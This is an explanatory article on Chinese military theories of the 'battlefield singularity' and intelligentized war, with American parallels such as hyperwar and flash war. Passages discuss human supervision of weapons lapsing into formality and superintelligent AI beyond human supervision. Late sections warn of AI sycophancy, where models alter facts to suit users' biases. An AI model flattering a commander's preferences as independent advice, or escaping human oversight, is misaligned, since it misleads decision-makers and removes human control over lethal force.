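# The battlefield singularity and Chinese strategic thinking on AGI in war

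## The Chinese military and its vocabulary for future war

"Battlefield singularity" (战场奇点) is a Chinese military term for the point at which combat moves too fast for people to direct it decision by decision. Since 2016, some officers and defence scholars in China have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is pushing war towards that point, and that the side with better algorithms will win. A few have also asked what would happen to military power if machines could match or far outdo people at most mental work. American officers and officials have had similar ideas, and Chinese authors often cite them.

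Much of this writing comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and relies on terms that mean little to outsiders.

### The PLA and its schools

The PLA has about two million people on active service in its ground, naval, air and rocket forces and several smaller arms. It belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and is older than the People's Republic. In a speech from August 2017, officially translated as *Build Our Military into a World-Class Force*, Xi (2025) calls for a military that, in this order, "obeys the Party's command", can fight and win, and behaves well.

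The Central Military Commission, a Party body, commands the PLA. Xi Jinping chairs it, and the chairman has the final say. The state formally has its own commission, but the two usually have the same members and the distinction has no practical effect.

Many PLA colleges, including those that train infantry officers and naval engineers, produce theory about future war. Three larger institutions matter most, and Xi presented new flags to all three at a ceremony in July 2017.

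The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's central research body. Peking University's profile of the academy, *军事科学院简介* (2021), calls it the highest institution for military research and a think tank for the Party leadership and the Commission. Its work ranges from strategy to weapons engineering and military medicine. In the Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield*, Brent Eastwood, a former US infantry officer, called it arguably the PLA's leading institution for developing doctrine, the agreed principles by which a force fights.

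The National Defense University is directly under the Commission and trains the most senior commanders. At the 2017 ceremony, Xi described it as a base for producing people who can run joint operations, in which the army, navy and air force fight under one plan, according to CCAS's *China-PLA*. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, is the PLA's main school of science and engineering and houses the Tianhe supercomputers. Xi asked military institutions at the same ceremony for world-class theories as well as world-class technology, according to *Keep eye to future, Xi urges* (Zhao, 2017).

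### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

PLA theorists sort wars by their "form" (战争形态). In a 20 June article in PLA Daily (2019), the PLA's official newspaper, a contributor set out a test for when a new form has arrived. The main weapons must change in kind, and this decisive change must then lead to changes in how forces organise and how they fight. By this test, there have been four forms so far: cold-weapon war (blades and bows), hot-weapon war (gunpowder), mechanized war and informatized war. Hsieh (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, reports that the PLA expects intelligentized war to be the fifth. Modern planning concerns mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war.

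In mechanized war, the two sides destroy each other with machines and explosives. The standard examples are the armoured columns and bomber fleets of the Second World War. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, summarises a more abstract account from the Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, in which war draws on materials, energy and information, and combatants win mechanized wars with the first two.

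In informatized war (信息化战争), networks join sensors, command posts and precision weapons, and each side tries to blind or paralyse the other's network. Chinese thinking was shaped by the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition struck Iraqi radars and command posts with guided weapons before its ground troops advanced. According to a 2019 commentary by Masaaki Yatsuzuka for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the PLA studied the war and began to plan for "local wars under high-tech conditions"; in the 2000s it replaced that phrase with local wars "under conditions of informatization".

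In intelligentized war (智能化战争), AI becomes as central as information technology was before it. Yatsuzuka's example is the drone swarm. A swarm of 67 unmanned aircraft was unveiled at an exhibition in Zhuhai in 2016, and a year later the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 together. A pilot on the ground can't steer that many drones one by one, so the aircraft have to coordinate among themselves.

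"Intelligence" in this vocabulary means the capacity to think (智能). Chinese has a separate word, 情报, for the information that spies and reconnaissance units collect.

PLA writers disagree about how much intelligentized war will differ from informatized war. Iida found that some, including Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University, compare AI with gunpowder and the steam engine and expect an equally large military revolution. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called intelligentized war "the highest form of informatized warfare". Li Dapeng, a naval engineer, took a position between these. He argued that intelligentized war must be a higher level of informatized war because AI is a kind of information technology, but that it could still prove as revolutionary as nuclear weapons, depending on how far the technology advances.

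Two civilian scholars, Jia and Wang (2020), firmly favor continuity. *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, their article on how AI affects the form of war, treats present-day AI as a tool that processes data by definite rules. It makes individual weapons more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets forces work in looser networks, and speeds up decisions. In their view, the result is still informatized war, with smarter components.

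The dispute matters more for theory than for procurement, because the PLA's stated policy since 2020 has been to pursue all three stages at the same time.

### Li Minghai's definition

No Chinese law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare. Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine, makes this point and adds that China has not explicitly defined "mechanization" or "informatization" either. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, also found no official definition. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveyed 52 articles from Chinese official and military media and found that most describe intelligentized warfare without defining it.

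The definition of intelligentized warfare that foreign analysts quote most comes from Li Minghai of the National Defense University's National Security College. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) identifies him as a senior colonel, one rank below major general, and deputy director of a centre on war and crisis response. Yatsuzuka found the definition in an article Li wrote for PLA Daily in November 2018. Li defines intelligentized warfare as integrated war based on an Internet of Things system, in which forces use intelligentized weapons and matching methods of fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains.

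In this definition, the Internet of Things is a network of physical objects, such as sensors, vehicles and weapons, that exchange data automatically. The cognitive domain is what commanders, soldiers and leaders perceive and believe, so a forged video that misleads a general counts as an attack in that domain. The definition is partly circular because it explains intelligentized war in terms of intelligentized weapons, and it leaves open how much autonomy a weapon needs to qualify. Li Shijiang and his colleagues offered a shorter definition, a form of war supported mainly by AI technologies and methods, which leaves the same question open.

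### The OODA loop and the place of the human

Chinese and American authors both measure the speed of war with the OODA loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. A fighter pilot observes (sees an aircraft), orients (works out whose it is and what it is doing), decides (to turn and attack) and acts. By then the situation has changed, so the cycle begins again. A side that completes its cycles faster forces the other to respond to a situation that no longer exists.

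Chinese writers describe the same OODA loop in slightly different terms. An article in PLA Daily (11 February 2020) translates "orient" as "adjust" (调整), while Li Minghai uses "judgment". Jia and Wang call the loop the "Boyd cycle".

On 18 May 2021 a contributor to PLA Daily (2021) used the loop to show how fast war had accelerated:

| Conflict | Length of one OODA cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days |
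| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | almost real time |

The last entry refers to drones that carry both sensors and weapons. Another contributor to PLA Daily (2021) described that July how Azerbaijan used them against Armenian air defences and ground troops. Such a drone can find a target and hit it almost at once, but that is the time for a single strike, and a headquarters still takes longer to plan the next day's fighting.

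If machines run parts of the decision loop, someone has to decide what role humans play in it. Suppose a battery of interceptor missiles guards an airfield, and its radar detects an attacking missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre a second. The crew has thirty seconds to respond before the missile arrives.

With a human *in* the loop, the computer tracks an incoming missile and proposes a shot, but fires only after an officer approves. If four missiles arrive together, the officer must approve four shots in the same half-minute. With a human *on* the loop, the computer fires under rules the crew set beforehand, while the officer watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the crew switches the system on and takes no further part. On-the-loop supervision can become a formality, because an officer with three seconds to object will rarely manage to.

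Air defence is also one of the areas where some PLA researchers would give AI the most authority. A 2019 article by Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Science, summarised by Iida, divides command into three levels. At the tactical level, which covers single engagements, it proposes giving AI systems command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, because human reactions are too slow. A person should take direct charge in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in complicated surroundings. At the campaign level, where staffs plan operations and allocate forces, AI could take over part of the work. People would still make strategic decisions, above all when to start and end the fighting and whether to use weapons that cause mass casualties. Much of this remains a proposal. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military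 Affairs*, reports that PLA researchers still consider AI-enabled command a distant prospect.

The loop is also shorthand for the stages of war. The PLA Daily writer of February 2020 called informatized war "human in the loop" and intelligentized war "data in the loop", in which people only help sort the data that sensors collect. Three months later, a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that in such a war human supervision might weaken badly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions, and that a country with almost no time to react would be more tempted to strike first.

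### AGI, superintelligence and a Chinese term with two meanings

The AI in a drone or an air-defence battery does a narrow job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most mental work, so one system could plan a campaign, draft a treaty and design a radar. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. The line between AGI and superintelligence is blurry in practice, because a machine that plans as well as a person but a thousand times faster would already outperform any human staff.

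PLA authors know the distinction but do not always keep to it. The editor's note to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an essay in PLA Daily, describes AGI as intelligence on a par with humans'. But the essay itself counts large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, as a representative form of AGI. It mentions superintelligent AI separately, as something people might be unable to supervise.

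The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also difficult to translate. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" in the sense of "for general use". The term can therefore mean a machine with human-level abilities, or merely AI that works for many purposes, as opposed to a system that only reads X-rays. An official who wants factories and hospitals to adopt 通用人工智能 may not be thinking of machines that match the human mind.

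This ambiguity can affect how analysts read Beijing's strategy. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to that strategy, based largely on the phrase's appearance in policy documents. The English translator of Rong and Hu objects that much of his evidence fits the "general-purpose" reading better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had pointed out the ambiguity a few months earlier.

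Context sometimes shows whether the Chinese phrase means AGI or general-purpose AI. Rong and Hu write the phrase once in Chinese and then switch to the English letters "AGI", which the translator takes as a sign that they mean the stronger idea. They also write about machines that surpass human beings, which supports that reading. But in an afterword on the same page, the editor Ye Chaoyang uses the Chinese characters to describe AI's progress from specialised to general systems, and the translator renders them as "general-purpose AI". Where a text has no such clues, a translator who writes "AGI" is making a choice that the Chinese author may not have made.

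### The kinds of text

Leaders' speeches exist in public and restricted versions. Xi's August 2017 address is available in an official English version. Xi's *On Strengthening and Revitalizing the Armed Forces*, a collection for internal study by officers at regimental level and above, includes a November 2017 talk in which he told the Commission's joint command centre that the danger of war was not far away.

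The government also issues defence white papers, which explain policy to readers at home and abroad. The 2019 white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". Yatsuzuka notes in his NIDS commentary that the PLA's actual strategic guideline, which covers doctrine, unit composition and training, remains secret.

The books officers learn from come below these. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, a title that both the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University have used for published volumes. Journals carry longer arguments. Some are military or technical, such as *National Defense Technology*, where a senior staff officer of the Eastern Theater Command wrote about intelligentized war in 2019. Others are civilian, such as an international-relations journal at Peking University that published Jia and Wang.

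Many of the boldest claims come from signed newspaper essays. PLA Daily prints these essays, which are usually short, on a page called "Military Forum" (军事论坛). One column there, devoted to intelligentized warfare, had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. Such essays predate the interest in intelligentized warfare. In *Information Warfare*, an English excerpt from two PLA Daily articles, Wang and Li (1995), researchers at the Academy of Military Science, explained what was then the new kind of war, beginning with a definition by an American lieutenant general.

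## AlphaGo and the claim that war will outpace human thought

English-language accounts of the battlefield singularity go back to a short signed essay. China Military Online, a website run by PLA Daily, published it on 18 March 2016, three days after the computer program AlphaGo finished beating one of the world's best players at the board game Go. In the essay, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that AI would change the rules of war and that fighting could become too fast for the human mind. The term "battlefield singularity" echoes "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. An American counterpart, "hyperwar", appeared the next year.

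### A board game as a lesson in command

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The game has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to check them all, and for decades good human players beat every program. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo overcame this problem with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) explains that its "policy networks" choose moves and its "value networks" judge how good a position is. DeepMind trained them on games between human experts and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, by four games to one.

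By 2 April the Academy of Military Science's journal, *China Military Science*, had already published a summary of a workshop on the match and its implications for military command. The participants came from the academy, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, cites the workshop as one of several high-level meetings that followed the match. *Battlefield Singularity*, her 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes the PLA as learning from a game, whereas it had traditionally learned from other countries' wars.

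Computers had helped to aim guns and track aircraft for decades, but AlphaGo seemed to do something closer to a general's work, such as giving up ground in one corner to gain more in another. In January 2017 Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, asked whether AI would command future wars. Kania cites her article for the view that AlphaGo's wins were a turning point, because a machine had handled analysis and strategy comparable to what war demands. In a June 2017 PLA Daily article on whether AI could replace commanders, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao likened the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy.

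Chinese military researchers were already interested in AI before the match, so its influence is easy to overstate. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University, had published a book on the subject in the early 2000s. In January 2016, six weeks before the match, he wrote in PLA Daily that an "intelligentized" military revolution was beginning. A month earlier, People's Daily had profiled Liu Zhong of the National University of Defense Technology, who was working on an "external brain" for command and control. The match gave people like Pang and Liu a vivid example and probably a larger audience. In August 2016, the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for using AI in operational command, planning and decision support, although Kania does not say that AlphaGo prompted the call.

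AlphaGo was also a foreign program. Kania cites the April workshop as evidence that the PLA feared another "generational gap" with American forces, like the one that had opened in information technology. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese world champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, in eastern China, and censors banned websites from showing the match live. Kania suspects they did so because AlphaGo belonged to Google, whose services China blocks. A Chinese team had reportedly planned to challenge AlphaGo with its own program but apparently never managed to.

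### Chen Hanghui's argument

In her report for the Washington think tank, Kania wrote that "certain PLA thinkers" expected a trend towards a battlefield singularity. Her endnote, number 91, names only Chen's essay, and the next two notes refer back to it. Her essay from that June, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, also cites only Chen for the idea. So at this point, her only source for the plural "thinkers" is one author at an army command college. Other officers did worry about the speed of decisions. For example, Kania cites a July 2016 article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya when she writes that the need for speed could make forces rely more on AI, which is a more modest claim than Chen's.

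As Kania summarises it, Chen's argument has four steps:

1. AI, together with a closer joining of people and machines, lets forces make decisions faster.
2. Each side uses this speed to seize the initiative, OODA loops shorten, and the pace of operations rises until the human mind can't keep up.
3. Commanders can no longer take part in every decision. They move from in the loop to on the loop, where they keep the final authority.
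4. Armies reorganise around this. Intelligent machines become the main fighters, and people plan, administer and command.

The argument depends on competition between armies. If two armies use drones to hunt each other's artillery, and the guns drive off within a minute of firing, an army whose officers take two minutes to approve each strike will always be too late. An army whose software attacks within ten seconds can hit the guns before they move. The slower army will lose its own guns unless it also lets software decide or finds another way to protect them, so its generals may hand over the decision even if they dislike doing so.

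In this summary, Chen keeps people on the loop as supervisors. Elsewhere in the report, Kania writes that people within the PLA recognize that future war could require taking humans out of the loop altogether, and she suggests that the PLA might be less averse to this than the American military. The two positions can be close in practice, because supervision easily becomes a formality.

Kania hedged these claims. In a note to her remark about taking people out of the loop, she wrote that the PLA probably had no consensus on the issue. She described the PLA as still in the early stages of speculation and experimentation, and her conversations with its academics turned up no coherent, agreed theory of AI in war. She saw some "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in the writing. She also cited Li Renbo and Huang Jin, who in September 2017 called for "cool thinking" about AI and wanted the military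 to apply it only where operations required it.

Kania's other main caveat was that the PLA's senior officers are reluctant to delegate decisions. Better communications have made this worse, because a general can now bypass several layers of officers and direct a small unit himself, a habit known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Kania thought such a general might welcome a machine as a way around subordinates he doesn't trust, or might refuse to give it a decision he would never give a captain. She did not expect full autonomy soon. The PLA is also a Party army, and software can embarrass the Party. In 2017 the Chinese technology company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they produced comments calling the Party corrupt and incompetent.

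Later PLA writers kept much of Chen's view but gave people a firmer role. In a 2020 survey of the debate, Iida found that PLA authors expected officers and AI to normally make decisions together. They expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting, while people withdrew from the front to decide strategy and command campaigns.

### What a game of Go can prove

Chen's conclusion holds only if combat moves faster than people can and machines judge military situations well enough for commanders to rely on them. AlphaGo is evidence only about judgment, because it beat Lee by choosing better moves. Go players take turns, so even a program that calculates a thousand times faster than its opponent has to wait for him to move. It can't act twice before he acts once, as a faster enemy could in war.

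The match is weak evidence even about judgment in war. Go has fixed rules, and both players see every stone. Commanders work from reports that may be late, incomplete or forged. Their enemy can cut their radio links or attack from a direction they had ruled out, and neither side has to wait for a turn.

The fixed rules also made AlphaGo's training possible. It could play itself over and over, and each finished game gave it a definite result to learn from. A simulated war also produces a winner, but the result depends on what the programmers assumed about morale, supplies and how often weapons fail. If they assumed that a frightened battalion keeps advancing, the software will learn plans that depend on it. Such assumptions are hard for the PLA to check because, as Kania notes, it lacks combat experience and has struggled to make its training realistic. She adds that it might have trouble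 collecting and sharing the data that military algorithms need about its own and enemy forces.

Hidden information alone doesn't guarantee that human commanders will outperform AI. Since AlphaGo, programs have beaten professional poker players, who can't see one another's cards. But poker, unlike war, has a known deck and fixed rules. In 2017, Kania noted that AlphaGo was "narrow" AI, built for one task, yet had found tactics that human players had not discovered. She expected its techniques to spread to other problems.

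Some military problems look a bit like Go. Assigning twenty interceptors to twelve incoming missiles is one, because engineers know roughly how the weapons behave and can simulate the attack many times. Judging whether an enemy's retreat is a trap is much less like Go. The AlphaGo analogy therefore supports machine judgment in parts of war, but it is weakest for the strategic decisions for which people most admire great commanders.

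### How fast is too fast?

The pace of combat that a headquarters can keep up with depends partly on how many people work there and what they have to do. The word "singularity" suggests a limit fixed by the human brain alone.

Suppose five officers review drone sightings and decide which ones to pass to the artillery. Each can review 30 an hour, so together they clear 150. If 200 sightings arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 50 an hour. After four hours, 200 sightings are waiting, and a new one will wait an hour and twenty minutes for an answer, by which time the target has probably moved.

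Now suppose software filters out half the sightings before an officer sees them, because they are duplicates or show friendly vehicles. Only 100 an hour reach the officers, who can still clear 150, so they clear the backlog in another four hours.

The same reasoning works as a formula. Let *a* be the number of cases that arrive in an hour, *f* the share that software removes, *n* the number of officers and *r* the number each can review in an hour. People keep up as long as

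*a* × (1 − *f*) ≤ *n* × *r*

Without a filter, 200 cases arrive each hour and the officers can handle only 150, so they fall behind. Filtering out a quarter of the cases would stop the backlog growing. Adding two officers would also stop it, by raising capacity to 210 cases an hour. The threshold at which people fall behind depends on the task, the tools and the number of staff, as well as the speed of the brain.

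Adding officers doesn't help when each case has its own short deadline. An officer who reviews 30 cases an hour takes two minutes over each, so even a hundred officers working at that pace couldn't review a missile warning in the thirty seconds available at the airfield. Kania points out that air defence and ship-borne missile defence are already highly automated. In a sense, the singularity has already happened for these tasks, though people still command the wars in which the weapons are used. A staff planning next week's operations is still far from that point.

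In the example, the filter removes 100 sightings an hour. If two of those are real targets, officers miss two targets every hour without knowing it. The officers keep up with their queue, but whoever designed the filter has decided what goes into it. A headquarters could therefore keep a person in the loop for every strike and still lose control of part of the battle.

The formula also leaves out the need for extra officers to coordinate with one another. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, examined three ways of organising a staff with AI and found that smaller staffs produced better options more quickly than large traditional ones. The smaller staffs still needed experts to check the AI's recommendations and to take over if the networks failed.

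American experiments suggest that the gain from software can be large. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes a trial in which coders from industry and the US Air Force spent two weeks building AI tools, which staff officers then used in high-pressure conflict scenarios. If all five officers in the imaginary headquarters worked seven times faster, together they could clear 1,050 sightings an hour. But the enemy can buy software too, which may increase the number of decisions the officers have to make. They will fall behind if that number grows faster than their speed, and Chen's argument, at least as Kania reports it, doesn't show whether it will.

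Jia and Wang, the civilian scholars who expect war to remain informatized, accept that AI speeds up the OODA loop. They think AI leaves nuclear deterrence stable and may even help preserve the fragile balance between the great powers. Their article shows that a reader can agree with Chen that AI speeds up war without agreeing that it will lead to a new kind of war.

### The "digital chief of staff"

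In 2026 a Chinese experiment appeared to test whether machines already outpace officers. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had built an AI system to assist the commander of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. Press reports called the system, which combines large language models with live battlefield data, a "digital chief of staff". According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian report based on the South China Morning Post, its main job is to identify the missing facts on which a mission depends and rank them by urgency.

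The researchers tested the system in a simulated amphibious assault with five military experts, who had served for 12 years on average and had studied amphibious warfare. As armoured units pushed inland from the beach, the system detected enemy movement but not the enemy's reserves. It flagged this missing information as a danger and recommended sending reconnaissance units, which could uncover an ambush. When electronic jamming disrupted communications, it recalled vital data with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

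The best-known result is a 43 per cent gain in speed, but the outlets that repeated it disagree about what was compared. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders, as does Focus, a Ukrainian magazine. CW Pakistan reports instead that the AI let the command team act 43 per cent faster than before. Digi24 and the Russian writer Alexander Ageev each make both claims in the same article.

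The disagreement affects whether the test supports Chen's prediction. If the AI alone beat the officers, they were the bottleneck, much as Chen predicted. If officers with the AI beat their own earlier speed, they kept up by using it. The second reading looks more likely, because the detailed explanations in CW Pakistan, Digi24 and Ageev all say that the AI shortened the OODA loop so that the human team could act sooner. It also fits a tool designed to assist a commander. However, several reports describe the test as a contest between the system and the five experts, so the question remains open.

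If the figure means 43 per cent more decisions an hour, the five officers in the earlier illustration could make about 215 an hour instead of 150, enough to handle 200 sightings without a filter. But the figure measures only speed, and faster decisions can still be bad.

The 90 per cent figure also changed meaning as it was repeated. In Digi24's account, it measures how accurately the system recalled vital data under jamming. The Defense Post describes it as accuracy in identifying relevant information. Ageev presents it as the effectiveness of the whole system, although a system can recall data accurately and still give bad advice.

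Reports also differ on whether the PLA uses the system. *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* describes a reported deployment, while The Defense Post describes a test. One simulated scenario with five experts would be weak grounds for giving it to real battalions. The researchers acknowledged a "cold start" problem, in which the system has no data to work from when a commander is new or has no record of past decisions. According to Focus, they trained it for coastal operations and have not tested it in cities or mountains.

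Another Chinese team has given an AI the highest command in joint operations, but only in computer simulations. The AI makes decisions without human interference, according to *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, an article reposted on the website casawi.eu. The researchers built it because their simulations gave poor results without a top commander, and human commanders could not always take part. Its purpose was to make experiments easier to run, so it is weak evidence about whether the PLA would trust such a system with troops.

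### Limited brains in human-machine teams

On 24 November 2026 PLA Daily published an essay by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng that begins with an argument close to Chen's but reaches a different conclusion. They argue that command has always depended on a few people at the top. Information travels up the chain, and the commander judges it from experience. A staff can help, but in their view it only extends one person's experience a little and can't overcome the physical limits of the brain. Once the battlefield produces more information than the brain can process, judgment becomes less accurate.

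Chen expected such limits to push commanders out of individual decisions. Zhang and Meng instead want to join the commander to the machine, which would measure and calculate while the commander judges quality and value. For instance, an algorithm might search a mass of intercepted messages for an enemy commander's habits, leaving the officer free to think about what that enemy wants.

Much of the essay is about the backlog of data that commanders will face in intelligentized war. It says they used to piece together a picture from scraps but will now have far too much information, so software should remove the noise, rank what is left and check how reliable and recent it is. The essay treats this filtering as purely beneficial and doesn't discuss what happens if the software discards a report that mattered.

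Zhang and Meng also expect uncertainty to grow, unlike officers who hope AI will make the battlefield transparent. With so many things changing at once, the best plan may be out of date before anyone finds it, so they advise commanders to choose a plan that is good enough in the time available. Software would list the options, estimate the odds and drawbacks of each, and estimate how likely the enemy is to attack in each direction. The commander would place his forces accordingly. If the software gave a 60 per cent chance of an attack in the north and 40 per cent in the south, a commander who wanted certainty would send everyone north, but one who followed Zhang and Meng's advice would keep a substantial force in the south as well.

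Zhang and Meng also propose a network in which soldiers, drones and command posts would each observe and judge for themselves, and which would keep working if the enemy destroyed a headquarters. This fits badly with the command culture that Kania described, because senior officers who direct small units over the heads of their subordinates would have to give up a lot of control. Zhang and Meng do not say how the PLA would persuade them to do so.

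Their preference for human-machine teams fits the position of PLA Daily, which printed the essay. The newspaper has maintained for years that AI can't replace commanders, according to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. The essay gives this position a practical justification, since the machine supplies speed and the officer supplies judgment. But the officer needs enough time to judge, and the essay doesn't specify how much. It also never mentions a battlefield singularity, so it leaves open what should happen when a human-machine team is still too slow.

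Zhang and Meng do see a benefit in disagreement. When an officer gives the system his first instinct, it may respond with the opposite advice or a plan he had never considered. But that June, PLA Daily had called models that alter facts to match their users' biases a "severe threat", as Liu (2026) reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The "digital chief of staff" may have this problem, because it seems to rely on a record of the commander's past decisions. If it learns his usual preferences from that record, it could present them to him as independent advice.

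## Hyperwar, the American version of the idea

In July 2017, sixteen months after Chen Hanghui's essay, two Americans made a similar prediction in "On Hyperwar", an article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. John Allen was a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded the coalition forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain ran SparkCognition, an AI company in Texas. Their term "hyperwar" became a common American name for war at machine speed.

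### Allen and Husain's prediction

In the Second World War, "hyperwar" referred to fighting in many theatres at once. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from Husain and Allen's later book, redefines it as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes nearly the same words from the 2017 article. Allen has also defined the term more loosely. At a Pentagon-sponsored session summarised by NSI (2021), he called it the acceleration of conflict through advancing technologies, which would cover almost any faster weapon.

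The *Proceedings* article opens with an attack on an American destroyer. A cyberattack blinds the ship's sensors and locks its defences, then a swarm of autonomous weapons arrives, and the fight is over before the sailors can react. In an interview that August, C4ISRNET's *Emerging Hyperwar Signals AI-Fueled, Machine-Waged Future of Conflict* (2017), Husain described a larger attack, in which an aircraft carrier and its escorts might face AI-guided cruise missiles together with swarms of armed drones and small, fast boats. He doubted that carriers would remain as hard to challenge as they had been since 1945.

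Much of Husain and Allen's case is about how many decisions an army can make. An officer can make only so many before he needs rest, but an army can copy decision-making software onto as many cheap computers as it can buy. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who decided appeals wrongly when they were short of glucose. Other researchers dispute that finding because the cases did not come up in random order, but few would deny that tired officers make mistakes.

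Husain and Allen also expect software to coordinate attacks better than a staff can. Suppose a defender has ten guns at each of ten posts, and the attacker has 50 drones. If the drones spread out evenly, the guns outnumber them two to one, but if all 50 strike one post, they outnumber its guns five to one. If they finish before the neighbouring posts can help, they can do the same to the next. Generals have always tried to concentrate forces like this, but Husain and Allen think machines could gather the drones, attack and scatter again faster than any human headquarters.

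Their claim about logistics is weaker. They write that robotic soldiers will need mainly energy and ammunition, since nobody has to feed them or evacuate them when they are hit. But machines also break down, and Husain's company, SparkCognition, sold software to predict when they would. In the interview, Husain urged the US government to fund predictive maintenance and language software, both of which SparkCognition made. His commercial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason for caution about phrases like "infinite" command capacity.

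In hyperwar, people provide "broad, high-level inputs", and machines plan, carry out and adapt the operation. Husain told his interviewer that humans would still choose whether to start hostilities. He thought a person might also be needed to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in small conflicts and in peacetime. In his view, reducing human control too far too soon would compromise safety, but keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy. He didn't answer the interviewer's question about what part people would play in ending wars.

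### An older American argument

Thomas Adams had made much of the case sixteen years earlier in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. Adams (2001) argued that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and that warfare had begun to leave "human space". One of his examples was the Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship at close range and can find, track and shoot at a target by itself. He also noted that a Senate committee had added $246.3 million in 2000 to speed up work on unmanned combat systems.

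Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) calls Adams's article "prescient" and cites it as an example of how reluctantly many in the military argue for autonomous weapons. Adams could make his point without AlphaGo because a Phalanx, which has nothing like a general's judgment, already makes a decision that a sailor would make too slowly.

Some Americans were skeptical of such predictions. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) pointed out that analysts in the 1960s had also expected human performance to matter much less in future combat. He thought reports of human obsolescence were exaggerated in both periods.

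### Scharre and the market crash

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, considers how a war fought at machine speed would end. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, describes Chen's singularity and Allen and Husain's hyperwar as similar ideas.

Scharre points out that armies build each unit from three to five smaller ones because a commander can't manage a hundred subordinates directly. AI has no such limit and could coordinate thousands of drones, each moving separately towards a common goal. People would set the swarm's goals and supervise it but leave the details of the fighting to AI. Scharre expects armies to give up more decisions gradually. Humans might choose to start a war and then be unable to control its escalation or stop it when they wanted to. He thinks this would probably take decades.

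In an earlier book, *Army of None*, Scharre compares the danger to automated share trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. No one had ordered the crash, which happened because trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. A five-second automatic pause in a Chicago futures market helped to stop it. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too far too quickly, but no comparable body can halt both sides in a war. Scharre calls the military equivalent of such a crash a "flash war".

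Two patrol drones could start a hyperwar. The first flies closer to identify the second. The second drone's software treats the approach as an attack and jams the first drone's radio. The first drone's software treats the jamming as the start of a strike and fires. Each rule might have looked sensible to the officers who approved it, but the two sides may never have tested their rules against each other's because both keep them secret.

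The comparison with markets has limits. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, so in this respect war is worse. On the other hand, trading programs can send orders around the world in a fraction of a second, while drones have to fly within range and soon run out of ammunition. The analogy fits cyberattacks and missile defence much better than a tank battle.

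### The technological singularity

The "singularity" in "battlefield singularity" comes from a different debate. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the idea of a technological singularity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. Kurzweil's reasoning relies on the exponential growth of computing power, an idea he had already applied to war in *May the Smartest Machine Win* (Kurzweil, 1993).

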